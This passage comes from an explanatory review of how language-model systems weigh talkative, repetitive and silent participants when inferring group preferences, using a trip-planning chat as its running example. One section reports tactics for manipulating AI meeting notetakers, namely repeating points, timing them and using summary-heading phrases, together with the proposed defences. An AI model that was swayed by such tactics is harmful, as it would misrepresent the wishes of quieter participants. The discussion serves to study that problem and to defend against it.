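Jim's repetition raised the estimate about half as much as two additional supporters did. The students could reasonably have concluded that Jim felt strongly, but that would explain only part of the 0.77-point increase. Jim is one of five, so his own rating would have to rise by almost four points to lift the group's average that much, and a supporter has at most two or three points left to rise. The result also held among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken. In a smaller experiment with 60 students, on whether a company should hire an outside chief executive, three comments from one person produced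 a higher estimate (6.05) than three comments from three people (5.60).

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports a similar weakness in language models. The researchers gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, one version from a government body and the other from a social media user. They then strengthened the user's side in three ways and measured how far the models' answers moved.

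| Change to the social media side | Average shift in answer probability |
|---|---|
| A second user, with the information printed twice | 33.9 points |
| The same user, with the information printed twice | 30.0 points |
| A second user, with the information printed once | 6.2 points |

Printing the text twice had a far larger effect than adding a second person. If models treat preferences the same way, Ana's second message about the coast could count for more than a brief "+1" from someone else. However, these were older models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and they picked an answer without reasoning. The questions were also about facts. A second source can help establish what is true, whereas a second person who wants the coast is another person whose wishes count.

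### What summaries keep

Many systems summarise a conversation first, and later steps cannot use anything the summary omits. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured how well summaries preserve each speaker's contribution. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates and had five models write 2,000 summaries in English. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech.

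Scoring a summary separately for each speaker catches errors that scoring it as a whole misses. In a toy debate about spending on doughnuts, a common similarity measure gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions and only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase. Applied to each speaker separately, the same measure gave the swapped version 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

A speaker's place in the debate had a large effect. The paper's regression coefficients give these predicted scores, where 1 would be a perfect match:

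| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct summary | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, organised summary | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, direct summary | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, organised summary | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, direct summary | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, organised summary | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

In the organised version, the model summarised each speech under fixed headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined these summaries heading by heading before writing the final summary. This made the scores more even, partly because it represented the first speakers less well in some cases.

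Cunningham and colleagues also separated omission from misrepresentation. The summaries generally represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they included more of what those parties' members had said. They represented speakers of languages other than English less well, even when the summarising model worked from official translations. The study did not test whether people who spoke more were better represented.

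Still, talkative people benefit indirectly from position, because they are more likely to speak at the beginning or end. If the ten turns of the trip chat came in random order, someone with five of them would have the first or last turn 78 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for someone with one.

It is less clear whether summaries favour the beginning or the end of a conversation. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) had ten small open models summarise 2,773 English and French conversations for *PoSum-Bench*. All ten favoured the beginning more often than the end in short English conversations, but nine favoured the end more often in French calls to a transport company.

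Sun and colleagues' index of bias was between 1.34 and 1.62 in short conversations and below 0.1 in longer ones. They warn that this drop may only mean that the models covered long conversations poorly. The size of the index is also hard to interpret. In short conversations, a summary copied from the first 15 per cent of the text scored 1.48, about the same as the models' summaries, and summaries copied from the middle scored even higher.

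One large study appears to contradict the idea that summaries favour particular speakers. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) compared 2,500 real call-centre conversations with summaries by 20 models. They measured 15 kinds of distortion, and the change in balance between customer and agent was among the smallest, averaging 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries covered 98 per cent of the speakers.

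But this measure treats speaking share as the correct share. If someone takes 80 per cent of the turns, a summary scores perfectly when 80 per cent of its statements come from that person. A low gap therefore means that the models roughly preserved each person's share of the talk. Preserving those shares may suit a record of a call, but it is a poor basis for weighing four people's wishes. Each call also had only two sides, so it would have been hard for a summary to leave one out entirely.

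### A minority can be loud

Being in the minority is different from being quiet. Dev is both, since he alone objects to 12 June and he writes one word. Ben is in the minority on the place but writes more than Chloe. If the other three all preferred the hills and Ana sent the same five messages, she would be in the minority, but a system that counted sentences would still give her what she wanted.

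This distinction limits what we can learn from studies of large public consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. A small model trained on human ratings then scored how well summaries by 18 language models represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were lower for people who thought they held a minority view, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

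When the researchers instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size did not explain the gaps. But the gaps were modest, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters.

Everyone in that study gave one opinion, so nobody could dominate by talking more. The results show that an unusual view can be underrepresented in a summary even when everyone has the same chance to speak. In a conversation, a quiet person with an unusual view could be underrepresented both because they say little and because few others share their view.

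### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have tested how a language model's inferences change when one participant talks more or less but everyone's preferences stay the same. The study by Weaver and colleagues comes closest, but it used human readers and a few isolated comments.

A suitable test could start with a script in which four people have assigned preferences and each reveals the same amount about them. Researchers would then lengthen one person's part to 50 or 75 per cent of the words, using three kinds of extra text: repeats of what the person had already said, small talk, and new facts about the person's preferences. Varying who talks most and where the extra messages fall would separate the effect of speaking share from the effects of personality and message position.

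For each version, the model would estimate every person's utilities, give its confidence in those estimates, and recommend a deal. New facts should make its estimates for the talkative person more accurate. Repeats should increase its confidence only slightly, and small talk should change nothing. None of these additions should change its estimates for the other three people. A further version would spread the repeated statements across three people, as Weaver and colleagues did, because real added support should change the recommendation. A system that reacted as strongly to one person's repeats as to three supporters would be treating one person's view as the group's.

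### Talking to the notetaker

If summaries favour certain ways of speaking, people can learn to use them. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this AI summarization optimization, by analogy with search engine optimization. Participants who are speaking mainly to the software that writes the official record may repeat a point, raise it early or when the meeting changes topic, and use phrases that match the headings of a typical summary, such as "key takeaway" or "action item".

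The essay's argument is based on research on summaries and search engines, not on measurements of the tactics in real meetings. The studies above provide some experimental support for the effects of repetition and position, but none tested whether colleagues could use them to change a decision. The risk is still plausible, especially if people consult only the summary when they later disagree about what the group decided.

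A participant can use this tactic without talking much. Ana could replace turn 9 with "Key takeaway: we all want the coast on the 12th", which is short, comes near the end and attributes one preference to everyone. A limit on words per person would not catch it. The system could catch it by recording who wrote each statement separately from whose preference it describes, then checking what the others had written.

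Evron and Schneier expect social pressure, company rules and technical defences in response. The technical defences include giving repeated content less weight, recording where each statement came from, and discounting stock phrases. They also mention weighting statements by the speaker's role, but here that could replace a bias towards talkative people with one towards managers. Discounting stock phrases could penalise someone who says "the key point for me is the cost" simply to be clear.

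### When talking more does mean caring more

A good objection to ignoring speaking share altogether is that people have more reason to speak when they have more to lose. A participant who keeps returning to an issue may well have a larger stake in it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that customers who repeat themselves may be frustrated or feel that nobody has listened. They treat the loss of repetition as a fault in a summary, and found that the summaries they studied covered only 61.6 per cent of the kinds of repetition in the calls.

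A system can use how much someone talks as evidence of their stake without counting it repeatedly. Suppose 50% of people with a high stake send at least half the messages in a chat like this one, compared with 25% of people with a low stake. If Ana sends at least half the messages, that doubles the odds that she has a high stake. The system should apply this update once for the whole conversation, and only to its estimate for Ana, since her share of the messages is no reason to think that Ben or Chloe agrees with her.

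Even a single doubling may be too much, because people talk for many other reasons. Ana is organising the trip, so she has to write about houses and prices whatever she wants herself. Others may write more because they type quickly, enjoy chatting or are senior enough to speak freely. People may also repeat a request because nobody answered it. If the group had ignored Chloe's request to stay near 200 euros, she might have made it three times, even though her budget was the same.

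The inference is weaker still in reverse, since Dev says almost nothing and has a great deal at stake.

Testing the objection would require groups in which some people have more to gain than others and everyone can talk freely. Researchers could then check whether a person's share of the talking predicts their stake, after accounting for how talkative that person usually is.

### Keeping people equal when combining their views

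Telling a model to be fair, the simplest remedy, does not work reliably. When Cunningham and colleagues added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention, it did not significantly change the advantage of speaking early or late. With GPT-5, it made results worse overall. According to the paper's coefficients, the predicted score for a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

More specific instructions did somewhat better. Schuster and colleagues weakened the effect by telling models that repetition should not influence their choice, though usually not enough to restore the original preference between sources. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues raised coverage by an average of 3.6 percentage points across nine models with a prompt that targeted the distortions they had found. Extra training had a larger effect in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Together with a prompt about credibility,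 it cut the bias towards repeated information by up to 79.2 per cent.

A more dependable approach is to build a separate profile for each participant before combining them. Each profile would have the same fields, such as the favourite option and weight for each issue, with ranges to show the uncertainty. The system would then compute the group's result from the profiles, counting each person equally unless it has separate evidence about stakes. Ana's 72 words might make her ranges narrower than Dev's, but they would not make her preferences count for more.

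How the system combines the profiles matters as much as the profiles themselves. Cunningham and colleagues also tried summarising each speech separately and then having the model write the final summary from those notes. This didn't significantly reduce the bias in the two Claude models, and it widened the gap between the middle and the end of the debate in the two small models. A model that reads four profiles of very different lengths could favour the longest in the same way, so the system should combine them by calculation wherever possible.

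Merging repeated statements helps prevent overconfidence within a profile, but it can erase information. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, an instruction to count each source only once made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. It also made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate on independent reports, which they had been weighing correctly, because they now discarded two-thirds of them.

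Ana's messages show why merging repeated statements is difficult. She supports the coast in both turns 1 and 9, and the system can safely merge much of what she says about it there. In turn 5 she adds that she would be sad to return to the hills, and turn 8 shows that she would accept a house further from the beach to bring the price down. Reducing all of these messages to "Ana wants the coast" would lose her willingness to compromise. A better record would merge the repeated claim, keep the number of repetitions as weak evidence of how strongly she feels, and store the new details separately.

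The system should merge statements only within one person's profile. If Ben and Chloe each asked for a cheaper trip, merging their requests because the wording matched would turn two people's preferences into one. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) makes a similar point about news, where grouping all reports of the same event would combine copied articles with independent confirmations. When AI agents represent participants, the system should also check whether the agents share a model or sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such agents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. Three agents might all favour the beach because of the model they share, even if the people they represent do not prefer it.

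Some methods instead balance the input to a summary or the summary itself. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) selects a smaller, representative set of opinions before a model summarises them. *REFER* (2025) counts how often each opinion occurs and has a second model check the summary against those counts. If the system counts statements in a group chat, this check will make the summary weight Ana's views by how much she talked. Counting people would show one known supporter of the coast and three people whose views on it remain unclear.

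Giving every speaker equal space in the summary protects short contributions, but a model that must write 25 words about Dev may invent most of them. Using the same fields for every speaker, and letting the model leave some blank, would avoid this. Dev's entry could read "accepted the proposal in turn 9; preferences on date, place and cost unknown."

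## Silence and hidden disagreement

Dev's profile is mostly blank, and a system has to decide how to handle the gaps when the group is about to settle the trip. It could take his silence as agreement, as people often do at the end of a meeting. The risk is silent dissent, disagreement that a participant doesn't voice. After Ana proposed 12 June in turn 3, Dev wrote nothing for the next six turns and then wrote one word.

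### When silence counts as acceptance

People seldom say that they accept a proposal, so the person who made it has to infer acceptance from what happens next. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, worked out rules for this inference, mainly from 55 conversations between callers and the host of a personal finance radio show.

The rules rest on two conventions. The listener first has the chance to react just after a proposal, at a point Walker calls the attitude locus. People solving a problem together also follow a collaborative principle that requires them to show any disagreement they notice as soon as possible. The speaker can therefore infer acceptance if the listener doesn't object at that first chance.

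This is a default inference, which is reasonable until there is better evidence. Walker distinguishes three levels of evidence. A *hypothesis* is what the speaker expects before the listener has had a chance to respond, and it becomes a *default* once the listener has had that chance. *Linguistic* evidence comes directly from the listener's words. Different replies provide linguistic evidence of different things, but none of the replies below raises acceptance above a default.

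| Listener's reply | What the words show directly | Evidence of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| "Uh huh" | Attention | Default |
| Repeats the proposal | Attention and correct hearing | Default |
| Paraphrases it | Also that the listener understood it | Default |
| States something that follows from it | Also that the listener drew the inference | Default |
| Moves on to something else | None of these | Default |

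Even a perfect paraphrase proves only that the listener understood. Walker leaves out plain statements such as "I agree", which are easy to interpret.

Other evidence can outweigh a default, even if it doesn't include a "no". When the host suggested cashing in an insurance policy, one caller replied, "I wasn't considering cashing the policies, I was considering borrowing the money." She described only a past intention, but people normally assume that intentions persist, and this default outweighs the hypothesis that she had accepted the host's idea.

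Walker's rules suit a phone call better than a group chat. On the phone, the listener takes the next turn. Ana put "All good?" to three people, and Dev's "fine" came next, so we can't tell whether Ben and Chloe had read the question or had a chance to object. The system should treat their acceptance as a hypothesis until it has some sign that they saw the question. A written chat also lacks intonation, so a typed repetition such as "the 12th" could either query a proposal or accept it. In Walker's recordings, speakers queried a proposal by repeating it with a high rise at the end, and accepted it by repeating it with a middle or low tone at the end.

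The larger problem is that the collaborative principle covers only disagreements people have noticed, and assumes they want to reveal them. Walker found 31 rejections in the 55 conversations, but a transcript can't show how many callers thanked the host for advice they privately rejected.

### How much Dev's silence reveals

The system already uses Bayes' rule for offers and statements, and can also use it to quantify the evidence from silence. Suppose the system starts with a 0.4 chance that Dev objects to 12 June. It assumes a 70 per cent chance that he would stay silent through turn 9 if he objected, and a 90 per cent chance if he agreed.

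**chance of dissent after silence = (0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.28 ÷ 0.82 = 0.34**

Six turns of silence have lowered the chance only from 0.40 to 0.34. Silence is weak evidence here because Dev would probably say nothing in either case. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the rate of silence differs between the two cases, as the following examples show.

| Silent if he objects | Silent if he agrees | Chance of dissent after silence |
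|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.44 |

The first row describes a group whose members object freely, so silence suggests agreement. In the third row, dissenters are as likely to stay quiet as those who agree, so silence isn't evidence either way. In the last row, silence is a sign of dissent, which could happen among friends who say "yes!" to every proposed date they like. A system might estimate these rates from a group's past decisions, if it knows who later turned out to be unhappy.

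The system should not count the same silence several times, just as it should not with Ana's repeated support for the coast. If it treated five silences from Dev as independent, using the rates of 70 and 90 per cent, the chance of dissent would fall to 0.16. But if he stays quiet for the same reason each time, such as shyness, the later silences add little evidence and the chance should stay near 0.34.

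His "fine" is somewhat better evidence because he wrote it in answer to a question. If 60 per cent of silent dissenters and 90 per cent of silent supporters would reply that way, the chance that the group is about to choose a date he objects to falls only from 0.34 to 0.26.

In real groups, counting silent members can greatly change how much agreement appears. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 of the puzzle-solving chats that Karadzhov and colleagues had collected. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. In 57 groups, everyone who had posted ended with the same answer. When Shao also counted each silent member's last recorded answer, only 24 groups were unanimous.

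Neither figure is clearly right. Leaving out silent members hides any dissent among them, but a silent member may have been persuaded without updating their recorded answer. Of the 45 groups in which everyone posted, 23 were unanimous. The stricter count, which includes silent members' recorded answers, found only one unanimous group among the other 55, so outdated answers may well explain part of the gap.

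### Why people who disagree stay quiet

Speaking up has downsides. Dev would have to reopen a date that seems settled, delay everybody, and perhaps explain that it is his daughter's birthday. He may feel that this sounds trivial after Ben's sister's wedding. Status can also discourage people from speaking up, since objecting to a manager's plan may seem riskier than objecting to a friend's.

According to the spiral of silence, a theory from political science, people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid isolation or disapproval. Their silence makes the majority look larger, which discourages others from speaking. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) turns this theory into a mathematical model. It cites studies which found that the link between perceived support and willingness to speak remains strong online.

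In one version of their model, each person looks only at those who are currently speaking, and speaks if

**other speakers with a similar view ≥ threshold × all other speakers**

Suppose Ben, Chloe and Dev all preferred 19 June, the threshold was one half, and only Ana had spoken, in favour of the 12th. Ben, Chloe and Dev would each see no support for the 19th, so all three would keep quiet. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject something but each wrongly believes that the others accept it. A system reading the chat would be misled in the same way, because it would find one message for the 12th and none against.

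One objection could break the silence. If Ben spoke up for the 19th, Chloe and Dev would each see two speakers, one of them on their side, and would reach the threshold. A mediator could try to do the same by passing on a view anonymously. The model may overstate this effect, because a single open dissenter seldom produced much further opposition in YS's simulated discussions. Aranda and colleagues built the model for social networks and simulated more than two million agents, so four coworkers who know one another well may behave differently.

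In the original trip chat, Dev would be right to think that only he prefers 19 June. The others would lose very little by moving to that date, but they haven't said this. He may therefore mistake their agreement on the 12th for a strong preference and wrongly conclude that objecting is pointless.

### Supplying the relationships

A system needs to know about the participants' relationships to judge how likely a dissenter is to stay quiet. If Ana is Dev's manager, the chance that he would hide an objection might be 95 per cent instead of 70. His silence through turn 9 would then slightly raise the chance that he disagrees, to 41 per cent.

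Language models are poor at judging such relationships from a chat. In Lim and colleagues' restaurant chats, GPT-5 was only slightly better than chance at classifying how agreeably people responded to one another. It tended to choose "agreeable", so it could easily mistake deference for enthusiasm.

Telling the model about the relationships is a better approach. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* tested this on four models, which had to identify whom a speaker was addressing in Chinese television drama scripts. GPT-5 mini found exactly the right people 73.2 per cent of the time with no information about relationships, 79.3 per cent when the prompt gave only each person's relative rank (superior, peer or inferior), and 79.5 per cent when it gave the exact relationship, such as parent or spouse. The other three models gained up to 2.7 points. In a smaller set of English scripts, GPT-5 mini gained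 almost nothing, while the others gained between 3 and 8 points.

Knowing who ranks above whom was therefore nearly as useful as knowing the full relationship. A workplace system could take rank from an organisation chart or ask the participants, although a chart won't show informal deference, such as Dev deferring to Ana because he owes her a favour. The experiment concerned addressees, so it only indirectly supports using the same information to judge who might be holding back.

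### Simulating the silent member

A system could ask a language model to play Dev and say what he thinks, instead of interpreting his silence. Shao's main experiment suggests this would be unreliable. For each of the 100 puzzle chats, Shao created one agent per participant, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents discuss the puzzle. The agents all used the same DeepSeek model, with its reasoning mode either off or on, and could pass instead of speaking.

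| | People | Agents, no reasoning mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who never posted | 20.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Unanimous groups, where every person had posted | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |

The second row covers only the 45 groups without a silent human member, so human silence can't explain the gap. Letting every discussion run to a fixed length barely changed how often the agents agreed. Qwen3-14B, an open model from another family, also agreed too often, though less so.

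The groups' agreement did not mean they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7 per cent of the groups in reasoning mode were still unanimous, but 74.0 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The agents seem to have reached agreement differently with and without reasoning. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, the share of groups without reasoning that agreed unanimously fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so those agents depended heavily on what the others wrote. With reasoning, 91 per cent of groups still agreed, all of them on the correct answer. These agents were probably solving the puzzle themselves and abandoning the answers they had been given. A model playing Dev could similarly follow the other three or choose whatever date seemed most sensible to it.

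Instructing the agents to stay faithful to their roles reduced unanimity, but not to the human level. Reminding them of their original answers at every turn brought no further improvement.

This bias would be difficult to correct for in a matter of taste, because it may run the other way. Shao also simulated five groups of students, 20 people in all, discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents stuck to their assigned opinions more than the students did. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but choosing a weekend is more like that discussion than like a logic puzzle.

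Each of Shao's agents also began with the real person's private answer, whereas a simulation of Dev based on "fine" would have to invent one. The simulation might suggest objections for a mediator to ask about, but it shouldn't count as evidence that Dev agrees.

### Finding disagreements that nobody has noticed

Sometimes people stay quiet because they don't know they disagree. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some software. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older version that uses the language Lua. Neither has a reason to object, and both would honestly say no if asked whether they disagreed.

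Their method looks for the disagreement in people's answers instead of the transcript:

1. A language model reads the transcript, along with any public information about the participants' roles, and writes a few multiple-choice questions on points where they might differ.
2. Each participant answers every question alone.
3. A program flags the questions on which participants chose different options.
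4. The participants check whether each flagged difference is a real disagreement that the meeting left hidden.

The model only has to guess where people might differ. Their own answers show whether they do.

To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 300 conversations, each between two people who seemed to agree. Each person had private goals and unstated assumptions, and GPT-5.4 planted several hidden differences between the two people. Some were conflicting goals, but many were differences in interpretation, such as what a term meant, how much work a task included or what would count as success. Finding them is therefore a broader task than inferring preferences.

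Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions in the role of the participants. In the last step, GPT-5.4 rejected differences that were trivial, repeated or already discussed, and matched the rest to the planted ones. The researchers compared the method with simply asking a model to list the hidden disagreements. The scores are F1 in per cent.

| Model | Listing disagreements | Writing questions |
|---|---|---|
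| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 |
| IoA-Prober-8B (Qwen3-8B with extra training) | – | 51.8 |

The researchers tested nine models both with and without having them write questions, and writing questions helped every one, by an average of 13.5 points. They trained IoA-Prober-8B first on successful questions by GPT-5.4 and then by rewarding it for a high F1. Its lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but matching a much larger model is still useful for a group that wants to run the software on its own computers.

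Missing information limited these scores more than weak reasoning did. When given the participants' private goals and assumptions, GPT-5.4 scored 82.0 and even the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 75.8. A stronger model may guess better from the transcript, but it will still have to guess what participants didn't say.

For the trip, a suitable question would be "Which weekend would you choose if the house were free on all three?", with 5, 12 and 19 June as the options. If everyone answered honestly, Dev's answer would stand out. The difficult part is thinking to include 19 June, which nobody in the chat mentions. Training helped with this kind of gap, since 46 per cent of the planted differences that only the trained model found were on points that none of Qwen3-8B's questions had covered.

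A specific question can also work better than a general check such as Ana's "All good?" Liu and colleagues tested both on teams of AI agents solving 65 problems in which each agent held a different piece of information. Asking the agents whether they still disagreed added about seven rounds of discussion per problem but raised the share of correct answers only from 24.6 to 26.2 per cent, or by one problem. Specific questions from IoA-Prober-8B added fewer than two rounds on average and raised the share to 35.4 per cent.

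Bringing out dissent is especially valuable when the dissenter knows something the others don't. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* uses similar tasks, in which each agent has its own documents and decides which to show the group. An agent that hides its disagreement may also hold back the document that explains it. Dev's daughter's birthday is this kind of information, because the others might readily change the date if they knew about it.

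### Hidden disagreements in real meetings

Liu and colleagues also tried the method in 18 working meetings, mostly about research and software, with 43 participants. The meetings lasted from 9 to 90 minutes. Afterwards, each person answered questions from three models without knowing which model had written each question. They then judged whether the differences in the answers were real disagreements that the meeting had left unresolved. The number of disagreements found per meeting depends on how many people had to judge a disagreement real for it to count.

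| Who judged it real | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Everyone | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

The paper's headline figure of 2.89 uses the most lenient rule. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the person with the different view may be the only one who recognises the disagreement. That is reasonable, but the rule also counts differences that one person has read into a badly worded question. Having to choose an option may also create a difference between people who had never considered the point. Even so, the trained model found more than one disagreement per meeting that everyone accepted as real.

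IoA-Prober-8B also missed many disagreements, finding only 53 per cent of the 87 distinct ones that the three models found between them under the lenient rule. There may have been others that all three missed.

Only eight of these 18 meetings involved more than two people. Two people form one pair and four people form six, so a larger group has more chances to disagree on any question. The number of disagreements per meeting could therefore rise with group size even if any two members agreed just as often. A record of who chose which option is more useful to a mediator than this count, because a three-to-one split calls for a different response from a two-to-two split.

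The method may also work less well for someone like Dev, who already knows that he disagrees. If he expects Ana to see his answer, he can choose 12 June and keep his disagreement hidden. Liu and colleagues recommend getting everyone's consent and showing the questions and combined results to the whole group. They also warn against using the answers to monitor or evaluate employees. These safeguards stop a manager from using the tool in secret, but they don't guarantee anonymity in a team of four. If the results showed three votes for 12 June and one for the 19th, the others could probably guess that Dev cast the vote for the 19th, since only he has said nothing about the date, the place or the cost.

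## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

If a system infers that Dev may be hiding an objection, it can ask him by name. His answer can reveal things that no analysis of the chat would, but questions take up people's time, and a group will soon tire of a system that asks everyone about everything. At each step, the system must therefore choose a participant and a question together, or stop asking and recommend something.

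### What an answer is worth

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

**entropy = −sum over possibilities of (probability × log₂ probability)**

A yes-or-no matter has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, and 0 when the answer is certain. Expected information gain is the amount by which an answer should reduce the entropy, averaged over the possible answers:

**expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer**

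Suppose the house for June falls through and Ana proposes 3 July. Chloe has already said yes. The system estimates the chance that the date suits each of the others:

| | Ana | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 3 July suits | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Value of an honest answer (points) | 0.55 | 18.00 | 2.35 |

An honest yes or no would remove all the uncertainty about that person, so here the expected information gain equals the entropy, and Dev is the most informative person to ask. But entropy ignores what the group would do with the answer. The value of information takes this into account:

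**value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now**

In the last row of the table, only Ben can drive the minibus, so he alone can block the plan. A trip on 3 July is worth 100 points if it suits everyone and nothing if Ben can't come. It loses 20 points if it doesn't suit Ana and another 20 if it doesn't suit Dev. The group could instead choose 10 July, which costs more but suits all four, and is worth a guaranteed 60 points.

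Without any questions, 3 July has an expected score of 0.7 × (100 − 1 − 10) = 62.3 points, so the system would narrowly choose that date. If it asks Ben, it gets 89 points when he says yes and switches to 10 July for 60 points when he says no, which averages 80.3. His answer therefore raises the expected score by 18 points. Dev's answer would raise it by only 2.35, although the system has less information about him.

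The complete choice is over pairs of participant and question:

**net value of a pair = value of information − cost of asking**

If each question subtracts 3 points for the time and interruption, the system should ask Ben and then stop. If he says yes, 3 July is worth at least 60 points whatever Ana and Dev think, and if he says no, the group needs the other date.

The ranking depends on the alternatives. In the original chat nobody could block the plan, and moving from 12 to 19 June would lower Ana, Ben and Chloe's combined utility by only 0.14. Suppose Dev prefers one of those dates by 0.60 and is equally likely to prefer either. Without asking him, the system would pick the 12th. His answer would change that choice half the time, and each change would gain 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46, so the expected gain from asking is 0.23.

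### Choosing respondents in a survey

Expected information gain is easier to use than the value of information because it doesn't require assigning a value to every outcome. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for surveys that can reach only some of the target population.

Their system needs two trained models. One is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which they trained to predict a person's next answer from the previous ones. The other is a graph neural network, which links people to their demographic traits and to the answers they have given, and learns to predict missing links. The system then works in rounds:

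1. The language model estimates how uncertain it is about each member's answers to a set of target questions, which the survey never asks.
2. For each question it could ask, the model simulates every member's answer and recalculates the uncertainty. It adds up the reductions over all members and picks the question with the largest total.
3. The graph network places people who are likely to answer alike close together. The system divides them into clusters and puts the question to the person at the centre of each cluster.
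4. The system adds the new answers to the graph, and the network fills in an answer for everyone it didn't ask.
5. The real and filled-in answers both count as history in the next round, which uses a new question.

The researchers tested this on three American survey datasets. The CES election survey covered 3,326 people's views on 30 policies, OpinionQA covered social and political opinions, and Twin-2K covered mainly economic preferences. They trained the models on people from the South and tested them on people from the West.

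When a tenth of the CES respondents answered in each round, the system was 17.1 per cent more accurate on the target questions than the best comparison method after one round and 12.6 per cent more accurate after four. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The comparison methods didn't use the graph, and one picked its questions at random.

Accuracy after four rounds on the CES shows who benefited from being asked:

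| Whose answers the system received | Everyone | Hardest 10% | Hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (all filled in) | 0.760 | 0.477 | 0.420 |
| Half the people, picked at random | 0.793 | 0.714 | 0.720 |
| Half the people, picked with the graph | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.826 |
| Everyone's | 0.806 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

Picking people with the graph instead of at random raised overall accuracy by less than a point, but raised it by more than 10 points for the hardest 5 per cent, the people for whom having their own answers helped most. For them, filling in answers from similar people did worse than a coin toss on support-or-oppose questions. The gap looks larger than it would in a fresh sample because Ding and colleagues used its size to select this group.

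Planning several questions ahead added almost nothing. In each round, the researchers took the ten best questions, simulated three possible futures for each, and chose the question with the best average result. With a tenth of the people answering, accuracy was 0.485, compared with 0.488 for taking the best question each time. Planning ahead helped slightly with the people who were hardest to predict when few people could answer, but this advantage mostly disappeared when half of the people could.

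### From thousands of respondents to four colleagues

The survey method picks the question before the person, which can lead to a poor choice in a small group. Suppose a question about cost would remove 0.3 bits of uncertainty about each of the four colleagues, and a question about 12 June would remove 1 bit about Dev and nothing about the others. The totals are 1.2 and 1.0 bits, so the method picks the cost question. If only one person can be asked, that question removes 0.3 bits, while asking Dev about the date would have removed 1 bit. Choosing the question and the person together avoids this.

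Ding and colleagues prove that their two-stage choice stays within a constant factor of the best possible sequence, but one of their assumptions rules out questions whose benefit is concentrated in a very small part of the group. This assumption is reasonable for a survey of public opinion, but in a team of four, the most important question may concern only one person.

Filling in answers is a bigger problem. If the system asks Ana about the date as the group's representative, it will predict Dev's answer from hers, and perhaps from Ben's and Chloe's. All three prefer 12 June, so it will record that Dev does too. It will then treat this prediction as an answer he gave and never ask him, so it will miss the disagreement it was supposed to find.

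There is also little data for learning which people are similar. The graph network learned from a large survey with eight demographic traits per person, and nothing comparable exists for one team's weekend preferences. Without the graph, a language model could fill in each person's missing answers separately. Ding and colleagues tried this as a comparison method and found that it didn't reliably improve accuracy. The language model's predictions often became more overconfident in later rounds, especially when few people answered.

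In a small group, such as one with four people, a system can usually ask everyone about anything important. It should leave the answer blank for anyone it hasn't asked.

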